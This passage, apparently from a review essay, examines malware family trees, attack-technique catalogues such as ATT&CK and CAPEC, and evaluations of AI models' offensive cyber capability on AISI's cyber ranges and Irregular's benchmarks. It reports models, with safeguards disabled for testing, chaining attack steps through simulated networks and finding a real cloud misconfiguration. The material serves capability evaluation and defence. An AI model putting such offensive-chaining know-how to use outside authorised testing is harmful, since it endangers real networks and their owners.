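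Amalan and colleagues compared their score only with random guessing. A crude baseline such as sorting by code size would also have helped, because newer malware in this collection may simply be larger. The submission dates are imperfect, but the researchers had good reason to prefer them to the creation dates inside the files, some of which were in 1970.

### The Mirai case

Amalan and colleagues also used the tree to draw arrows between families. For each pair of families, they found the common ancestor and calculated the median distance from it to the samples of each family. The arrow runs from the family with the smaller median to the other, and its weight is the smaller median. A low weight is supposed to indicate a close relationship. To make the graph readable, they kept only each family's link to its most likely parent.

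For Mirai, they compared the result with a simpler measure of similarity, the number of imported or exported function names that two programs share divided by the number that appear in either. They also inspected the functions themselves.

| Family | Weight of the arrow from Mirai | Overlap in names with Mirai | What the code shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bashlite | 9.6 | 0.58 | Shares parts that scan for victims and stop other processes, but no attack functions |
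| Okiru | 10.0 | 0.82 | Nearly the same program, adapted to another processor |
| MooBot | 14.3 | 0.04 | A fork that kept the whole attack framework and added to it |
| Gafgyt | 17.1 | 0.07 | Attack functions with their own naming style, suggesting a parallel line |

The overlap scores would give the wrong history. MooBot has the lowest score, although it is a direct modification (a fork) of Mirai and contains 14 of the 37 attack, scanning and process-stopping functions that Mirai exports. Its developers built it with a different standard library, whose function names far outnumbered those from Mirai. Bashlite scores much higher even though it shares only a subsystem with Mirai. The arrow weights place MooBot more accurately but still put Bashlite closest to Mirai. Neither measure can distinguish a fork, a borrowed subsystem and a parallel line, because the difference depends on which functions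 two programs share.

The arrow to Bashlite, the source of Mirai's scanning code, also points the wrong way, probably because Bashlite changed quickly. Amalan and colleagues found that its samples drifted apart more than ten times as fast as those of some other families. A family that changes this fast ends up far from any common ancestor, and the rule for drawing arrows then makes it look younger than it is. Neighbor-Joining allows for different rates when it builds the tree, but the arrow rule assumes that all families change at similar speeds.

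Bashlite and Gafgyt may not be separate families. ThreatFox, a database of malware indicators, lists Gafgyt as an alias of Bashlite, along with Qbot, Torlus and Lizkebab. SC Media's *Millions of IoT devices enlisted into DDoS bots with Bashlite malware* also treats the two names as synonyms. Jeon et al. agree, although they date Qbot separately. Cozzi uses "Bashlite" more narrowly, for what was probably one of the first variants of Gafgyt. By any of these accounts, two of the five Mirai descendants that the researchers regard as confirmed belong to the same family.

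This family is also older than Mirai. Jeon et al. date the first appearance of Gafgyt to August 2014 and of Mirai to August 2016, and SC Media reports that Bashlite's source code leaked in early 2015. The arrow from Mirai to Gafgyt has some basis, though, because later Gafgyt variants such as Angels did take code from Mirai. Code moved from Gafgyt to Mirai and then back. A graph of families can show this only with a loop, which the usual definition of a lineage forbids. A graph of dated versions needs no loop, because each version borrows only from earlier ones.

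The graph also has arrows from Mirai to the ransomware Conti and the espionage malware Turla. Amalan and colleagues found no outside evidence for either link, and neither program has any of Mirai's distinctive functions. The two links have weights of 30.0 and 35.0, higher than those of the confirmed links, which might seem to justify discarding every link above some threshold.

Other parts of the graph show that this would not work. TrickBot, which began as banking malware, and BazarBackdoor are unrelated to Mirai, yet they are linked to it at 13.4 and 10.8, as closely as its real relatives. TrickBot, BazarBackdoor and Conti come from the same criminal group and share a lot of code, but the tree scatters the group's programs among unrelated families. A family of programs that steal login tokens for the chat service Discord has 22 links, including one to the ransomware Akira with a weight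 of only 4.5. The researchers attribute these links to ordinary tasks that much malware performs, such as reading files and sending data over the web.

Some links with high weights reflect real relationships other than descent. SmokeLoader installs other malware on computers it has infected. Its links to five such programs have weights between 34.1 and 52.0, and according to threat reports, criminals used it to deliver all five. A link's weight is therefore not enough to tell whether two families share an ancestor, do similar things or only appear in the same attacks. The method also has to connect every family to the tree, even those with no relatives in the collection.

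### Why a tree misplaces hybrids

Because a tree allows only one parent, a program that combines two others has no correct place in it. Suppose that program A has features {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and program B has {7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12}. An author takes half of each and produces the hybrid H, with features {1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9}. Counting the features that differ, A and B are 12 apart, and H is 6 from each of them. When a tree joins these three programs at one point, the branch leading to H has length

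[d(A, H) + d(B, H) − d(A, B)] / 2 = (6 + 6 − 12) / 2 = 0

H therefore lies exactly where the branches to A and B meet. Their common ancestor would normally be there, so the youngest of the three programs looks like the oldest. Applying MalTree's rule that shorter branches are older would give the same wrong result.

In real cases, a hybrid usually has some new code, which lengthens its branch, and the tree may contain other relatives of A and B. The hybrid then attaches to the family that contributed more of its code, or somewhere between the two.

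A phylogenetic network solves this by giving H two incoming arrows, one from A and one from B. Amalan and colleagues consider networks the principled choice for malware, because malware authors so often copy from several sources, but they note that networks are still hard to compute for large collections. One reason is that a network with k hybrids can contain up to 2^k different trees, since deleting either of the two arrows into a hybrid leaves it with a single parent. With 20 hybrids, the maximum is more than a million trees. Neighbor-Joining is fast because it makes one join at a time and never revises it, but it cannot give a program a second parent.

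Networks can also fit noise, as when the method of Ul Haq and colleagues inferred false mergers for FileZilla. In the wild, two families may share a function because one borrowed it, both inherited it, or both copied it from the same public library. A researcher would need good evidence, preferably dates and the functions themselves, before adding a second parent.

### What the studies claim about new families

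None of the three studies forecasts a new family. Cozzi writes that the goal was not a "future-proof" method of analysis. The method worked because device malware writers seldom disguised their code, though they could easily start doing so. Li and colleagues offer their data and software as a foundation for studying how malware has evolved.

Amalan and colleagues are more ambitious. They hope to spot emerging lineages early, but this remains untested because every sample they put in order was already in the tree. Adding a new sample means rebuilding the tree. They could have tested a forecast by using only the samples submitted up to 2020, predicting which branches would produce new families, and checking the predictions against the samples from 2021 to 2023.

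The researchers' most specific practical suggestion, which they did not test, is that SmokeLoader activity makes a later infection with password-stealing malware more likely. This may well be useful to defenders, but it is a prediction about which known programs criminals use together.

New variants of the device malware Gafgyt appeared at an almost constant rate during the period Cozzi studied, so by 2018 a forecaster could safely have expected more. Predicting what they would contain would have been much harder. About half of the samples matched the leaked source code at least partly, but only 740 matched a complete program, which suggests that most authors started from public code and changed it in their own ways.

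## Catalogues of attack techniques

Even a perfect malware family tree would connect programs, not techniques. To connect techniques, researchers need to agree on what the techniques are, and several organisations have compiled catalogues of them. The main catalogues group attacks by stage, goal or level of detail, but none records which techniques developed from others.

### How the catalogues arrange attacks

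The simplest is the Cyber Kill Chain, which the defence company Lockheed Martin introduced in 2011. It divides an attack into seven stages, as Huang, Dhanraj and Singh explain in *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025):

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker gathers information about the target.
2. Weaponization: the attacker prepares malicious software.
3. Delivery: the attacker sends it to the victim.
4. Exploitation: the malicious code runs.
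5. Installation: the attacker secures lasting access.
6. Command and control: the attacker opens a channel to the infected machine.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker pursues the final aim, such as stealing data.

The Kill Chain names stages but no techniques. It is useful for finding bottlenecks, because an attacker who fails at one stage usually can't reach the next. Rodriguez and colleagues built their evaluation on attack chains for a similar reason. The stages are uneven, though, because almost everything an attacker does after taking control of one machine falls into the seventh. *KillChainGraph* (Singh, Dhanraj and Huang, 2025) mentions an extended version that adds steps for exploring a network, moving between machines and gaining higher privileges.

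MITRE's ATT&CK lists individual techniques and groups them under tactics, which are the attacker's goals. Since version 7, it has also divided many techniques into sub-techniques. For example, sending a malicious attachment to a chosen person is a sub-technique of phishing. The tactics roughly follow the order of an attack, but an attacker can skip or repeat them.

ATT&CK has separate parts for company networks (Enterprise), mobile devices and industrial control systems. MITRE released the current version, 20, on October 13, according to its October *Updates* (2026). The Enterprise part now has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The release added techniques that target or use AI, and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

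MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describe how the previous major version split the Defense Evasion tactic into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment. Some techniques that were listed under the same tactic are now listed under different ones, although their histories have not changed.

MITRE also maintains CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification). MITRE's *ATT&CK Comparison* explains that ATT&CK is meant for people defending networks, while CAPEC describes how attackers exploit known kinds of weakness and is mainly for people building and testing software. Each CAPEC entry is at one of three levels: meta (a general approach), standard (a specific method) or detailed (a method aimed at a particular technology).

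MITRE's *Schema Documentation* (2023) defines a parent in CAPEC as a more abstract entry and a child as a more specific one. So although CAPEC looks more like a lineage than the other catalogues, its parent and child links don't show which techniques developed from which. CAPEC's "can precede" links connect entries that an attacker might use one after the other.

John Howard and Thomas Longstaff's *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (1998), an early academic scheme, describes an incident by seven properties instead of placing it in a single hierarchy. The properties are the attacker, tool, vulnerability, action, target, unauthorised result and objective. A vandal's attack and a spy's attack can then match on the tool but differ on the objective. The scheme resembles the lists of features that malware researchers compare, but it has only seven features, all very broad, so unrelated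 incidents will often match.

Irregular designed its taxonomy for testing AI models, and its five main capabilities are gathering intelligence, developing tools and malware, using existing tools, staying hidden, and getting into a system. In April 2025 the company added a separate entry for recognising that a system has a known flaw, which it had not previously distinguished from finding new flaws in code or exploiting them. A model may be good at one of these and poor at the others, so the change makes the taxonomy more useful for describing a model's skills.

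Irregular left out planning and orchestration because they are not specific to security, although it finds that they commonly limit what models achieve. ATT&CK had a related gap before version 20. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) found that it had no entries for AI that runs a whole attack autonomously. An evaluator who works only from such lists could test every part of an attack chain without testing whether a model can join the parts.

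### Why a kind is not a descendant

Phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trusted organisation to obtain confidential information, illustrates the difference between classification and descent. MITRE's *CAPEC-98*, the catalogue entry for phishing, lists identity spoofing as its parent and voice phishing as one of its children. This makes voice phishing a kind of phishing, but not necessarily a descendant of email phishing. Fraudsters were impersonating banks and officials by telephone long before most people had email, so email phishing might well descend from the telephone version. It might even have two parents, telephone fraud and bulk email advertising, and a catalogue of kinds has no way to record such a merger.

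Catalogues can also list related techniques under different headings. CAPEC's single entry for phishing corresponds to two in ATT&CK, Phishing and Phishing for Information. ATT&CK places them under different tactics because attackers use the first to get into a network and the second to learn about a target, but both are the same trick and presumably share a history.

ATT&CK lists both Phishing for Information and scanning a machine for open ports under the Reconnaissance tactic. The two techniques share a goal, but there is no reason to think that either developed from the other. An evaluator who mistook ATT&CK's headings for lineages would expect a model that scans ports well to be nearly able to write deceptive messages, and would overlook the much closer relationship between the two kinds of phishing.

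CAPEC's "can precede" links show the order of steps within one attack, which may take hours or weeks. Because they have a direction in time, they are easier to mistake for descent, but they don't show how attackers developed their methods over decades. Even the order within an attack can be ambiguous. MITRE lists counterfeit websites among the attacks that phishing can precede, but the same entry describes a typical attack in which the attacker copies the website before contacting the victim. The link makes sense from the victim's point of view, since the victim receives the message before visiting the site.

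The headings could still be useful for forecasting. Two sub-techniques of the same technique may well require similar skills, in which case a model that learns one should soon learn the other. An evaluator could check this without knowing the techniques' history, by comparing models' scores on tasks classified close together with their scores on tasks classified far apart. If the headings predicted models' progress well, a lineage would have to predict it better to be worth building.

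### Links inferred from attack records

Researchers have also tried to infer links between techniques from data. In *Learning the Associations of MITRE ATT&CK Adversarial Techniques*, Al-Shaer, Spring and Christou (2020) wanted to help investigators predict an attacker's other techniques from those already found. They took 66 hacker groups and 204 malicious programs from ATT&CK and noted which techniques public reports had linked to each. To avoid misleading results from very simple programs, they included only those with at least five techniques across five tactics.

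They measured the association between two techniques with the phi coefficient:

φ = (n₁₁ × n₀₀ − n₁₀ × n₀₁) / √(n₁ × n₀ × m₁ × m₀)

Here n₁₁ is the number of records with both techniques, n₀₀ the number with neither, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers with only the first or only the second. In the denominator, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of records with and without the first technique, and m₁ and m₀ are the same counts for the second. The coefficient is 1 if the techniques always appear together, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if every record has exactly one of them.

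Al-Shaer and colleagues used 1 − φ as a distance and repeatedly joined the closest techniques or groups of techniques. The resulting tree resembles those that malware researchers build, but it places techniques close together when the same attackers use them. To choose where to cut the tree into clusters, the researchers compared it with 1,000 trees built from random data for each possible number of clusters. This gave 37 clusters of techniques for the hacker groups and 61 for the programs.

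They then tested how much the use of one technique reveals about the use of another in the same cluster. By their threshold, 78% of techniques in the data on hacker groups and 60% in the data on programs were highly predictable. Six security experts agreed with 93% of the clusters. The results are encouraging for investigators, but the researchers calculated the 78% and 60% from the same records they had used to form the clusters. A test of prediction would require attacks they had left out of those records.

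The significance test also doesn't show that chance accounts for at most 5% of the clusters, as Al-Shaer and colleagues claim, because it compared the height at which whole trees split and didn't test individual clusters. Their check for clustering gave 0.60 for the hacker groups and 0.63 for the programs, on a scale where random data would score about 0.5 and strongly clustered data close to 1.

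### Why joint use is not descent

The simple cases in the table show what the phi coefficient can and can't reveal. The first two rows use invented sets of 20 attacks, and the last uses the 66 hacker groups that Al-Shaer and colleagues studied.

| Pair of techniques | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a malicious attachment, and relying on the victim to open a file | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.6 |
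| An old technique, and the new one that replaces it | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Two rare techniques, each recorded once, for the same group | 1 | 0 | 0 | 65 | 1 |

Al-Shaer and colleagues found that two techniques, sending a malicious attachment and getting the victim to open a file, were close together in their data. The two go together because the attachment usually does nothing until someone opens it. They are parts of the same plan, but neither descends from the other.

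A technique and its direct descendant may instead have a strongly negative association, because attackers have little reason to use both in one attack if the new technique does the same job better. A researcher who looked for ancestry only among techniques that often appear together would then miss such pairs.

Records of hacker groups complicate this further, because each one combines everything analysts have reported about the group, possibly over many years. If a group abandoned one technique for another, its record would list both, and without dates a reader couldn't tell whether the group had switched techniques or used the two together.

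Rare techniques also produce strong associations from almost no evidence. In the last row, a single group is enough for a perfect score. Al-Shaer and colleagues found that the clusters their experts doubted or were neutral about contained techniques with few occurrences.

In *Attackers reveal their arsenal*, Rahman, Basak and colleagues (2024) used 667 attack reports dated 2008 to 2022 to examine why techniques recur together. They found 425 statistically significant pairs of techniques and sorted the relationships within them into seven types. The three most common were that both techniques affect the same part of a system, that attackers use them in sequence, and that their implementations overlap. Overlapping implementations might reflect shared ancestry, but they might equally arise because both techniques need the same operating system function.

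The 594 techniques in ATT&CK at the time could form 176,121 pairs, and the 425 recurring pairs are about 0.24% of these. This is some of the better evidence that attackers favour a small share of the possible combinations. It probably exaggerates the concentration, however, since a pair of rare techniques could appear together several times without reaching statistical significance. The reports also cover only what analysts noticed and chose to publish.

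*Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2022), a study of 115 criminal groups and 484 malicious programs, found that running commands and transferring tools onto a compromised machine each paired with a relatively large number of other techniques. In MalTree, ordinary tasks such as reading files similarly linked unrelated malware families. In a lineage based on co-occurrence, these general-purpose steps could wrongly appear to be the ancestors of many other techniques.

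### Predicting later stages

Predictions from co-occurrence can still help defenders. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Know Your Adversary's Next Move with TIE* (2024) describes a model trained on more than 6,200 reports of real attacks, which cover 96% of ATT&CK's techniques. The model suggests techniques to look for based on those an investigator has already found. The developers added no artificial data, to keep the model from learning false associations.

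In KillChainGraph, Singh and colleagues used a language model trained on security texts to assign each ATT&CK technique to one of the Kill Chain's seven stages. For each stage, they trained four kinds of classifier to identify the technique described in a text, and combined the classifiers' answers in a weighted vote. Some stages had few examples, so they created more by replacing words with synonyms, paraphrasing sentences, and translating sentences into another language and back.

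In the detailed results, the combined classifiers achieved F1 scores, which account for both missed and wrongly assigned techniques, between 97.47% and 99.31%, but the abstract gives the highest score as 99.83%. These scores measure how well the system names a technique from a description, not how well it predicts what an attacker will do next. If reworded copies of one description appeared in both the training and test data, naming the technique would also have been easier than it appears.

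A later post by the same researchers reports that the system's top three suggestions included the correct technique 89.3% of the time. This is lower than the earlier figure for the first suggestion alone, although a test that allows three guesses should be easier, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the test.

KillChainGraph draws an arrow from a technique in one stage to a technique in the next if the similarity of their descriptions reaches a threshold, typically 0.7 to 0.9 out of 1. The code in Huang and colleagues' post uses 0.3, which would allow many more arrows. At any threshold, similar wording is weak evidence that attackers move from one technique to the other, because consecutive steps often involve quite different actions and two alternative ways of doing the same thing can have almost the same description.

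Singh and colleagues did not compare the predicted paths with the order of steps in real attacks. They demonstrated KillChainGraph on a short account of an invented attack. The account already ran from reconnaissance to data theft, so there was no later stage left to predict. Even so, in the path KillChainGraph produced, the attacker sent a link and finished by cracking passwords, whereas the attacker in the account emailed an infected document and stole financial data.

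In Help Net Security's article about the research, *KillChainGraph*, Huang recommends the system as a source of ideas for analysts to check. He expects it to work best on common threats because the team trained it on past attacks. This limits its value for forecasting new capabilities. Like the other systems, it can only choose from techniques already in the catalogue, so it could suggest using a known technique somewhere unexpected, but not a new one.

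### What an evaluator can use

The most immediate benefit of a catalogue is that evaluators can label each test with the techniques it requires and see which parts of an attack the tests miss. Shared names also let them compare tests from different companies, and compare the techniques models can carry out with those attackers actually use. Rahman and colleagues found that 19 techniques made up 37.3% of the uses in their reports, so an evaluator with limited time could begin with the common ones. Starting there would be a poor way to find rare techniques that cause unusual damage.

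Counting covered techniques can give a false sense of completeness. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describe case studies in which defenders had rules for detecting a high share of ATT&CK's techniques, but the rules missed many of the ways attackers carry out those techniques. Tests of models have the same problem, because passing one easy phishing task does not show that a model has mastered phishing.

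The totals also depend on how MITRE arranges its entries. The Enterprise part had 266 techniques in February 2020 and has 227 now, largely because MITRE turned many techniques into sub-techniques. In April 2026 it did the same with nine industrial techniques. Two of these, the use of default passwords and of passwords built into a device, became sub-techniques of a new entry called Insecure Credentials. A test suite that included both would have counted them as two techniques before the change and one after it, so evaluators need to state which version they used and count sub-techniques separately.

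The catalogues' most serious gap for tracing lineages is that they don't record when techniques originated. CAPEC's phishing entry is dated June 2014, when MITRE added it, many years after phishing became common. Entries can also disappear and return, as when version 20 of ATT&CK restored a mobile technique last seen in version 11. The reports that ATT&CK cites are a better source, because a technique must have been invented by the date of its earliest report. But many techniques predate these reports, and they would bunch together at the start of the record in no reliable order.

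The catalogues contain little information about how difficult each technique is. CAPEC has a field for the skill an attacker needs, and MITRE rates phishing as medium because it requires basic knowledge of websites. But this rating is a judgement about people, and a language model can easily write a convincing message and build a web page yet struggle with a step that a human attacker finds routine. Evaluators would have to measure difficulty for models by running them on the tasks.

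CAPEC does not record the ancestry of techniques, but it contains limited evidence of recombination. MITRE notes that a detailed attack pattern often chains together several standard ones. If an evaluator identified the components of each detailed pattern, a forecast could start with the patterns whose components a model already handles separately. This would require a reliable list of components and a test of whether the model can combine them, but no history of the techniques.

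## Tests of models on tasks, attack chains and cyber ranges

Evaluators already test models on both single attack techniques and combinations of them. They sort their tests by skill and difficulty, by phase of attack, by scenario, or by the network under attack. None of them sorts tests by which techniques descend from which, but the results help show how well success with separate techniques predicts success with several at once, a question that matters for any forecast based on lineages.

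### Separate skills, sorted by difficulty

Capture-the-flag tasks usually test one skill at a time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 96 such tasks, which cover finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of difficulty, based on the experience a human would typically need. Apprentice tasks call for one to three years in security, and expert tasks call for more than ten. The 70 tasks that AISI uses for comparisons over time include 25 at apprentice level but only 8 at expert level.

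Models have moved up these levels quickly. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

By May 2026 the suite was close to saturated and could barely separate the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, though AISI estimates that each would take a human expert more than eight hours. The model was limited to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). AISI keeps this limit low because success rates are otherwise too high for it to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate.

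In other suites, only the easy challenges are saturated. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares models on 50 challenges, and the two strongest solved 31. Most models solved nearly all the easy challenges and roughly half to two-thirds of the medium ones, but each solved only one to six of the 14 hard ones. The report concludes that expert-level challenges remain essentially out of reach. However, the suite contains only one expert challenge, which one model solved, so it provides weak evidence about experts' work in general.

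Results on Irregular's FrontierCyber suite suggest that models don't simply progress from easy tasks to hard ones. If they did, difficulty ratings would be enough to predict what models will learn next, and nobody would need to know which technique descends from which. The suite has 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, with no planted flaws, and Irregular grouped them in advance by expected difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on the suite.

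| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Difficulty ratings below Elite predicted almost nothing about the older model's performance. The newer model improved most on easy challenges, but it did better on hard ones than on medium ones. Some of this may be chance, depending on how many challenges each group contains. Even so, expected difficulty clearly leaves room for a better predictor. A challenge's ancestry might be one, although nobody has compared the two.

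### Google DeepMind's tests by phase of attack

The framework that Rodriguez and colleagues published in 2025 is now mostly of historical interest, but it remains a clear example of choosing tests by studying real attacks. The researchers analysed 12,000 instances of AI use that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued, and derived seven typical attack chains: phishing, malware, denial of service (overwhelming a system with traffic), intercepting communications, inserting commands into a website's database queries, planting malicious scripts in web pages, and exploiting flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

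These seven categories overlap. Phishing is a way to gain access, denial of service is a final aim, and the last category depends on what the defenders know. One real attack could easily belong to three of them, so an evaluator could not treat them as seven separate lineages.

To find the bottlenecks, the researchers chose 13 damaging past attacks, including WannaCry and SolarWinds. Ten of Google's security experts estimated what each phase would cost a typical Google specialist to repeat without AI. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the attack's total cost. Weaponization, the preparation of malicious software, was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and reconnaissance in seven. Only one or two experts estimated the costs for each attack. The estimates are also for a human attacker, and the phases that are expensive for a human may not be the ones a model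 finds hard.

Rodriguez and colleagues then selected 50 unpublished challenges that tested skills relevant to the bottlenecks and gave them to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It solved 11: both of the trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

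Those scores don't measure what current models can do, and they may have understated even the tested model's ability, because it could issue only 30 commands per challenge. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested the effect of such limits by giving up to 12 models token budgets far above the usual ones. Scores on several benchmarks, including cybersecurity tasks, kept rising as the budgets grew. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so a fixed low limit can increasingly hide progress.

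The difficulty levels in DeepMind's test also mixed the difficulty of individual techniques with the difficulty of combining them, which a lineage would need to keep separate. An easy challenge required exploiting one common vulnerability in a new setting, a medium one might require combining several exploits, and a hard one required several insights. The success rate fell from 50% on easy challenges to 14% on medium ones, which may have been because the individual techniques were harder or because the model couldn't combine them.

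### Scenarios built from real incidents

Irregular designed a benchmark to test this joining. *CyScenarioBench* describes how its developers study real incidents, note the attackers' decisions and constraints, and turn them into attack trees. An attack tree is a diagram of the ways to reach a goal and the conditions each step requires. The developers then build a new simulated organisation in which a model faces similar choices. Some scenarios include simulated employees who vary in how cautiously they respond to deceptive messages, or recordings of meetings in which someone mentions a password. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot have seen them in training.

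The framework has three levels. A task tests one capability, a path tests the sequence of steps along one branch of an attack tree, and a campaign offers several possible routes to the goal. Evaluators can then tell whether a model failed because it lacked a skill, lost track of the plan, chose a branch that led nowhere, or couldn't recover from its own mistake.

The links in an attack tree, like CAPEC's "can precede" links, show the order of steps within an attack rather than which technique descends from which. But the tree also shows which techniques have to work together, which a lineage does not.

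Irregular finds that models often perform well on individual tasks yet fail when they have to put them in order, and argues that tests of single tasks "therefore underestimate operational risk". But those failures would make single-task tests overestimate risk, because a model that passes every task separately and cannot combine them is less dangerous than its scores imply. Single-task tests can instead underestimate risk because a model may fail a particular task but find a way around it in a real network.

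Irregular acknowledges that the benchmark's measures of how errors build up over a long attack are coarse, and that it does not yet fully cover several models working together. The benchmark is also small, with ten scenarios used in Irregular's published comparison of OpenAI's models.

### AISI's ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model can attempt a whole attack chain. AISI's range The Last Ones represents a small company with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Cooling Tower involves industrial control systems. In both, the model starts with access to the network, so neither tests phishing or other ways of getting in.

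| Range | Model | Published in 2026 | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
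| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across its ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, but AISI cautions against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A disadvantage of using chains as tests is that once a model stalls, the evaluator learns nothing about how it would do on later steps.

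A month later, the newer version of the same model solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, and completed Cooling Tower three times after no earlier success. With only ten attempts, the size of the improvement on The Last Ones is very uncertain. The earlier result is compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and the later one with about 26% to 88%. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement. AISI points out that a large jump in capability does not always require a new model release.

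The ability to complete The Last Ones spread quickly. In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published a joint test with AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to let anyone download it. Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. By then, four publicly released closed models had also completed the range, the best of them in 6 or 7 attempts out of 10.

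These ranges are easier than most real targets in important ways. They have no active defenders, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and their designers built in a path to the goal. In April, AISI predicted that environments without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models, and said it would build harder ones.

### Zero Energy, a network with no planted route

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research, with separate office, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as having "no intentionally planted route to compromise".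 Each model's only objective was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research network, and it received no hints.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months preparing the range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The five hours in the headline refers to a single run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

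Twelve attempts is a small sample, and twelve successes would not be very surprising even if the true success rate were as low as about 80%. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

For lineages, how the models succeeded matters as much as whether they did. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments, built or repaired their own tools, and combined what they had learned from different systems. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, which contained a planted path and so may have given models less reason to experiment. However, GPT-5.6 Sol had the same reason to experiment on Zero Energy as the successful models, and it never solved the range.

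The result has several caveats:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit what the models will do in public use.
- Nobody was defending the network. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to the attack.
- One of Windows' security features was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
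- The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, whereas most organisations depend on the cloud.
- A mistake in the router's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside.

The router mistake weakens the claim that the models broke through every layer of a hardened network, but it affects the comparison between models much less, because GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same network and failed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the results evidence of a rapid advance since April, which seems right even with the caveats.

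Irregular was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra, finding that it could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The two findings do not necessarily conflict. FrontierCyber sets objectives on particular software and hardware, and a model that cannot break a very secure product may still get into a network by exploiting how the network's parts fit together.

### Five steps in a working cloud system

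AISI also used models against its own computers. Over two weeks, its staff looked for weaknesses in a staging copy of AISI's research platform, which runs on a commercial cloud service. The staging copy is a separate version for testing changes and contains no real data. The attacker in the exercise began with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other researchers' data.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that one model found an attack path of five independent steps for less than £150 in tokens. The attack was possible because of a misconfiguration that nobody at AISI had known about. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The underlying mistake also existed in the live platform, and AISI has since fixed it.

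This case is less controlled than a range, because AISI has not published success rates for repeated attempts, but it has the advantage that the weaknesses were real. Testing a model on each of the five steps separately could have shown whether it was able to perform them, but not whether it would notice that they fitted together.

AISI tried three methods, and the results suggest that letting a model act on a live system helped. A model that only read the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of those flaws turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. Models found the misconfiguration when they worked in the running environment, both on their own and with a researcher approving each action. In a live system, a model can try a step and see whether it works before planning the next.

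The cloud system also had the monitoring that AISI's ranges lacked in the spring. A basic commercial alerting system detected nothing, while a more advanced one flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to take on other identities. An attacker who must avoid such alarms cannot retry every step freely, which affects any estimate of how often a chain succeeds.

### Why scores on single techniques do not settle the matter

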